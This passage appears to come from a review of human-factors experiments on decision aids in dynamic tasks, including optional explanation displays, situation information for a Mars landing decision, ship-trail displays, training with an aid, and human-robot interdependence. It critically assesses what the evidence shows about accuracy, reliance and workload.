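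In both experiments, students were no better at telling good advice from bad when they could choose between the simple and detailed displays than when they had either one fixed. In the first, they followed 91% of good recommendations when they could choose, 92% when the display was always detailed and 88% when it was always simple. But they were also more inclined to agree with the aid when they could choose than when the display was always simple. Having a choice increased workload in the first experiment but not in the second.

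This is a direct comparison with a conventional explanation, but it is not very informative because the detailed display had no clear overall advantage in discrimination in these two experiments either. If the detail hardly helps, it makes little difference who decides when to show it. We also cannot tell from the results whether the detail helped on the missions where students asked for it. Those missions were probably harder, so lower accuracy on them would not mean the detail had failed.

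More basically, people who can choose when to see detail may not ask for it when the aid is wrong, and so may miss the mistake. Of the students in the second experiment who asked for detail at least once, 63% said they decided when to ask by how difficult the mission seemed. An aid can also be wrong on a mission that looks easy, and a student who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

Letting people choose when to see an explanation may still save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some people requested information as they needed it and others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose requested information on 68% of trials, decided faster and trusted the aid more, with similar accuracy. The time saved could be valuable in a changing task, but users would have to decide whether to ask just when they were busiest, and neither of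 Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments tested that. There is therefore some evidence that following Vogl and colleagues' advice to hide an aid's workings from Army pilots until they ask would save time, but not that it would improve judgment.

### Describing the situation instead of the aid

A user who cannot judge an aid's reasoning may still be able to judge its conclusion, given enough facts about the situation. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) tested this idea at Georgia Tech with 90 people who had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. A computer proposed a landing path, and six charts showed the path's speed, heating and other features. Participants made an initial decision, saw whether the computer agreed, and then made a final one.

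Before seeing the charts, some participants saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Others saw the same information and had to answer a question about each part, and the rest saw none of it. Half the participants in each of these three conditions only looked at the charts and the other half had to mark each one as good, bad or uncertain, which made six groups.

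The computer was always right, so participants were correct whenever they agreed with it. Before they saw the computer's view, participants without the situation information typically agreed with it in 60% to 85% of scenarios, and those with the information in 80% to 95%. The information therefore improved people's own judgment. After they saw the computer's view, agreement was about 90% with or without the information. The information did not significantly improve the final decisions, which are what matter in practice.

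Srivastava and colleagues also conclude that the information reduced over-reliance, because people without it were more likely to change their minds to match the computer. But the computer was always right, so changing one's mind to match it was a good decision. The information may even have made people slower to correct their own mistakes. Taking the middle of each range, people without it went from about 72% agreement to 90%, correcting nearly two thirds of their initial errors. People with it went from about 88% to 90%, correcting only about a fifth. These rough figures suggest that people who had studied the situation held on to their own view, even when it was wrong.

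In Wright and colleagues' convoy study, people with the fuller map were similarly more willing to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. Facts about the situation seem to make people rely more on their own judgment, which helps only if that judgment is good enough.

The Mars experiment had no time limit and no group that received the computer's reasons, so it cannot show whether facts are better than explanations when time is short. It does suggest that forcing people to engage with a display makes the task feel harder. Participants who had to mark each chart tended to report more mental demand and frustration than those who only looked at them, and they did not agree with the computer significantly more often.

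### Showing where the ships have been

In the ship-tracking task, the most useful facts are about the past. In two experiments without a decision aid, Patton and colleagues reduced how much people had to remember. On half the trials, the screen showed every ship's last nine positions as dots joined by lines.

In the first experiment, people found the hostile ship and named its behaviour correctly 66% of the time with trails and 57% without them. They made about the same number of moves (15.5 and 15.8) and took about the same time over each move, so they made better use of the same evidence when they had trails. Trails helped again in the second experiment, which used either three or six ships. Calculated from the test statistics, the benefit was about 0.5 standard deviations in each experiment, similar to the 0.43 that Tatasciore and colleagues estimated for a detailed display in the static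 vehicle task. Both figures are based on within-person comparisons. Extra information on the screen can therefore improve decisions in this dynamic task, and an experiment with only 33 people can detect the improvement.

Patton and colleagues think that trails help because people can see a ship's path instead of remembering it. If so, trails might help more with six ships than with three, but the benefit did not clearly differ. Patton and colleagues suggest that trails mainly help people work out what a suspicious ship is doing, while extra ships make it harder to find a suspect. An experiment of this size could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

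Trails have some advantages over the sentence that Patton and colleagues tested later. The sentence gave a count for one ship. Trails cover every ship, so players can compare the aid's choice with the other ships without looking away from them. Trails might also reveal when the aid has highlighted a harmless ship. If that ship is on patrol, its trail may show the straight side and corner of a rectangle, although the random moves would blur the shape. To test this, researchers would have to show trails alongside the highlighted ship and count how often people reject wrong advice.

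Two earlier studies of industrial process control found no improvement from trails, though people in those studies had to predict what would happen next. A real radar screen can show hundreds of ships, and Patton and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied the effect of clutter. A designer might therefore draw trails only for the ships that an aid rates as most suspicious. Even with trails, people were wrong a third of the time. *Research Projects*, Patton's account of this line of work, cites these errors as the reason for developing an aid that highlights a ship. The aid raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with 9 for the trails.

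### Practising with more evidence

In the 2023 experiment, people typically stopped gathering evidence before the highlighting aid's advice was most reliable. Clegg's *Research*, a summary of work by one of Patton's co-authors, reports that people also often leave an aid switched off when they have the choice. Explaining a single recommendation does not directly address either habit.

In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tried training instead. People studied the movements of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, so that they would experience how well this worked. Later they could decide how much evidence to collect and when to switch the aid on.

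Once they were free to choose, people collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they did better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that practicing good habits early can improve later decisions. Clegg similarly writes that making people gather more evidence while an aid is running can lead them to use the aid more.

The aid alone could have produced the improvement over unaided trials, so it is not strong evidence for the training. The 2023 aid greatly improved accuracy without any such training, and according to *Research Projects*, a machine-learning version gave mostly similar results. A stricter test would give one group the compulsory trials and let another choose freely for the same number of trials, then compare the groups when both could choose. A third group that read explanations would show whether compulsory trials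 or explanations change people's habits more.

Training of this kind, like an explanation given before the task, takes up no time once the ships are moving. But people may learn to use the aid more often without learning to recognise its mistakes. Greater use would still help if the aid were as reliable as the one in the 2023 experiment, but it could do harm with a less reliable one.

### How much the person and the machine depend on each other

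How the work is divided also affects what a user needs to know. Suppose a rescue robot searches one floor of a building while a person searches another. The person may need to know only which rooms the robot has finished. If the two have to lift a beam together, the person needs to know when the robot will arrive, and perhaps why its plan starts with that beam.

Verhagen studied interdependence, the mutual reliance between teammates, in simulated tasks in which people worked with agents that disclosed or explained information. The effects of disclosure and explanation on teamwork depended on the degree of interdependence. So an explanation that works well when a person only approves a machine's proposals may not suit a team that has to act together, even if the situation changes just as quickly in both cases. This is a reason to test explanations with the same division of work that users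 will have, though the finding is not enough to determine what a designer should display.

Verhagen describes a further experiment as giving first evidence that acting jointly with a machine helps people match their trust to its abilities. Joint action could therefore partly replace explanations. A person who lifts several beams with a robot learns what it can carry without stopping to read about it. The method is less suitable for rare and serious errors, because people would have to experience those errors to learn from them.

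Besides accuracy, explanations can affect how much responsibility people take for their decisions. In a study of morally sensitive decisions, Verhagen found that people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. In Salatino and colleagues' drone task, people felt less responsible when they had AI recommendations. Explaining consequences might offset that reduction, even if it did not change which option people chose.

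Verhagen also applied these ideas to a robot for firefighters. Crews usually steer such robots by remote control through a camera, which is difficult in smoke. The new system proposes where to go next, explains why, and then drives there by itself. A firefighter who no longer has to steer may have time to read the explanation, so removing another task may sometimes be the best way to make time for one. Verhagen cautions that the system still needs better software, further refinement with users, and training for the people who will use it.
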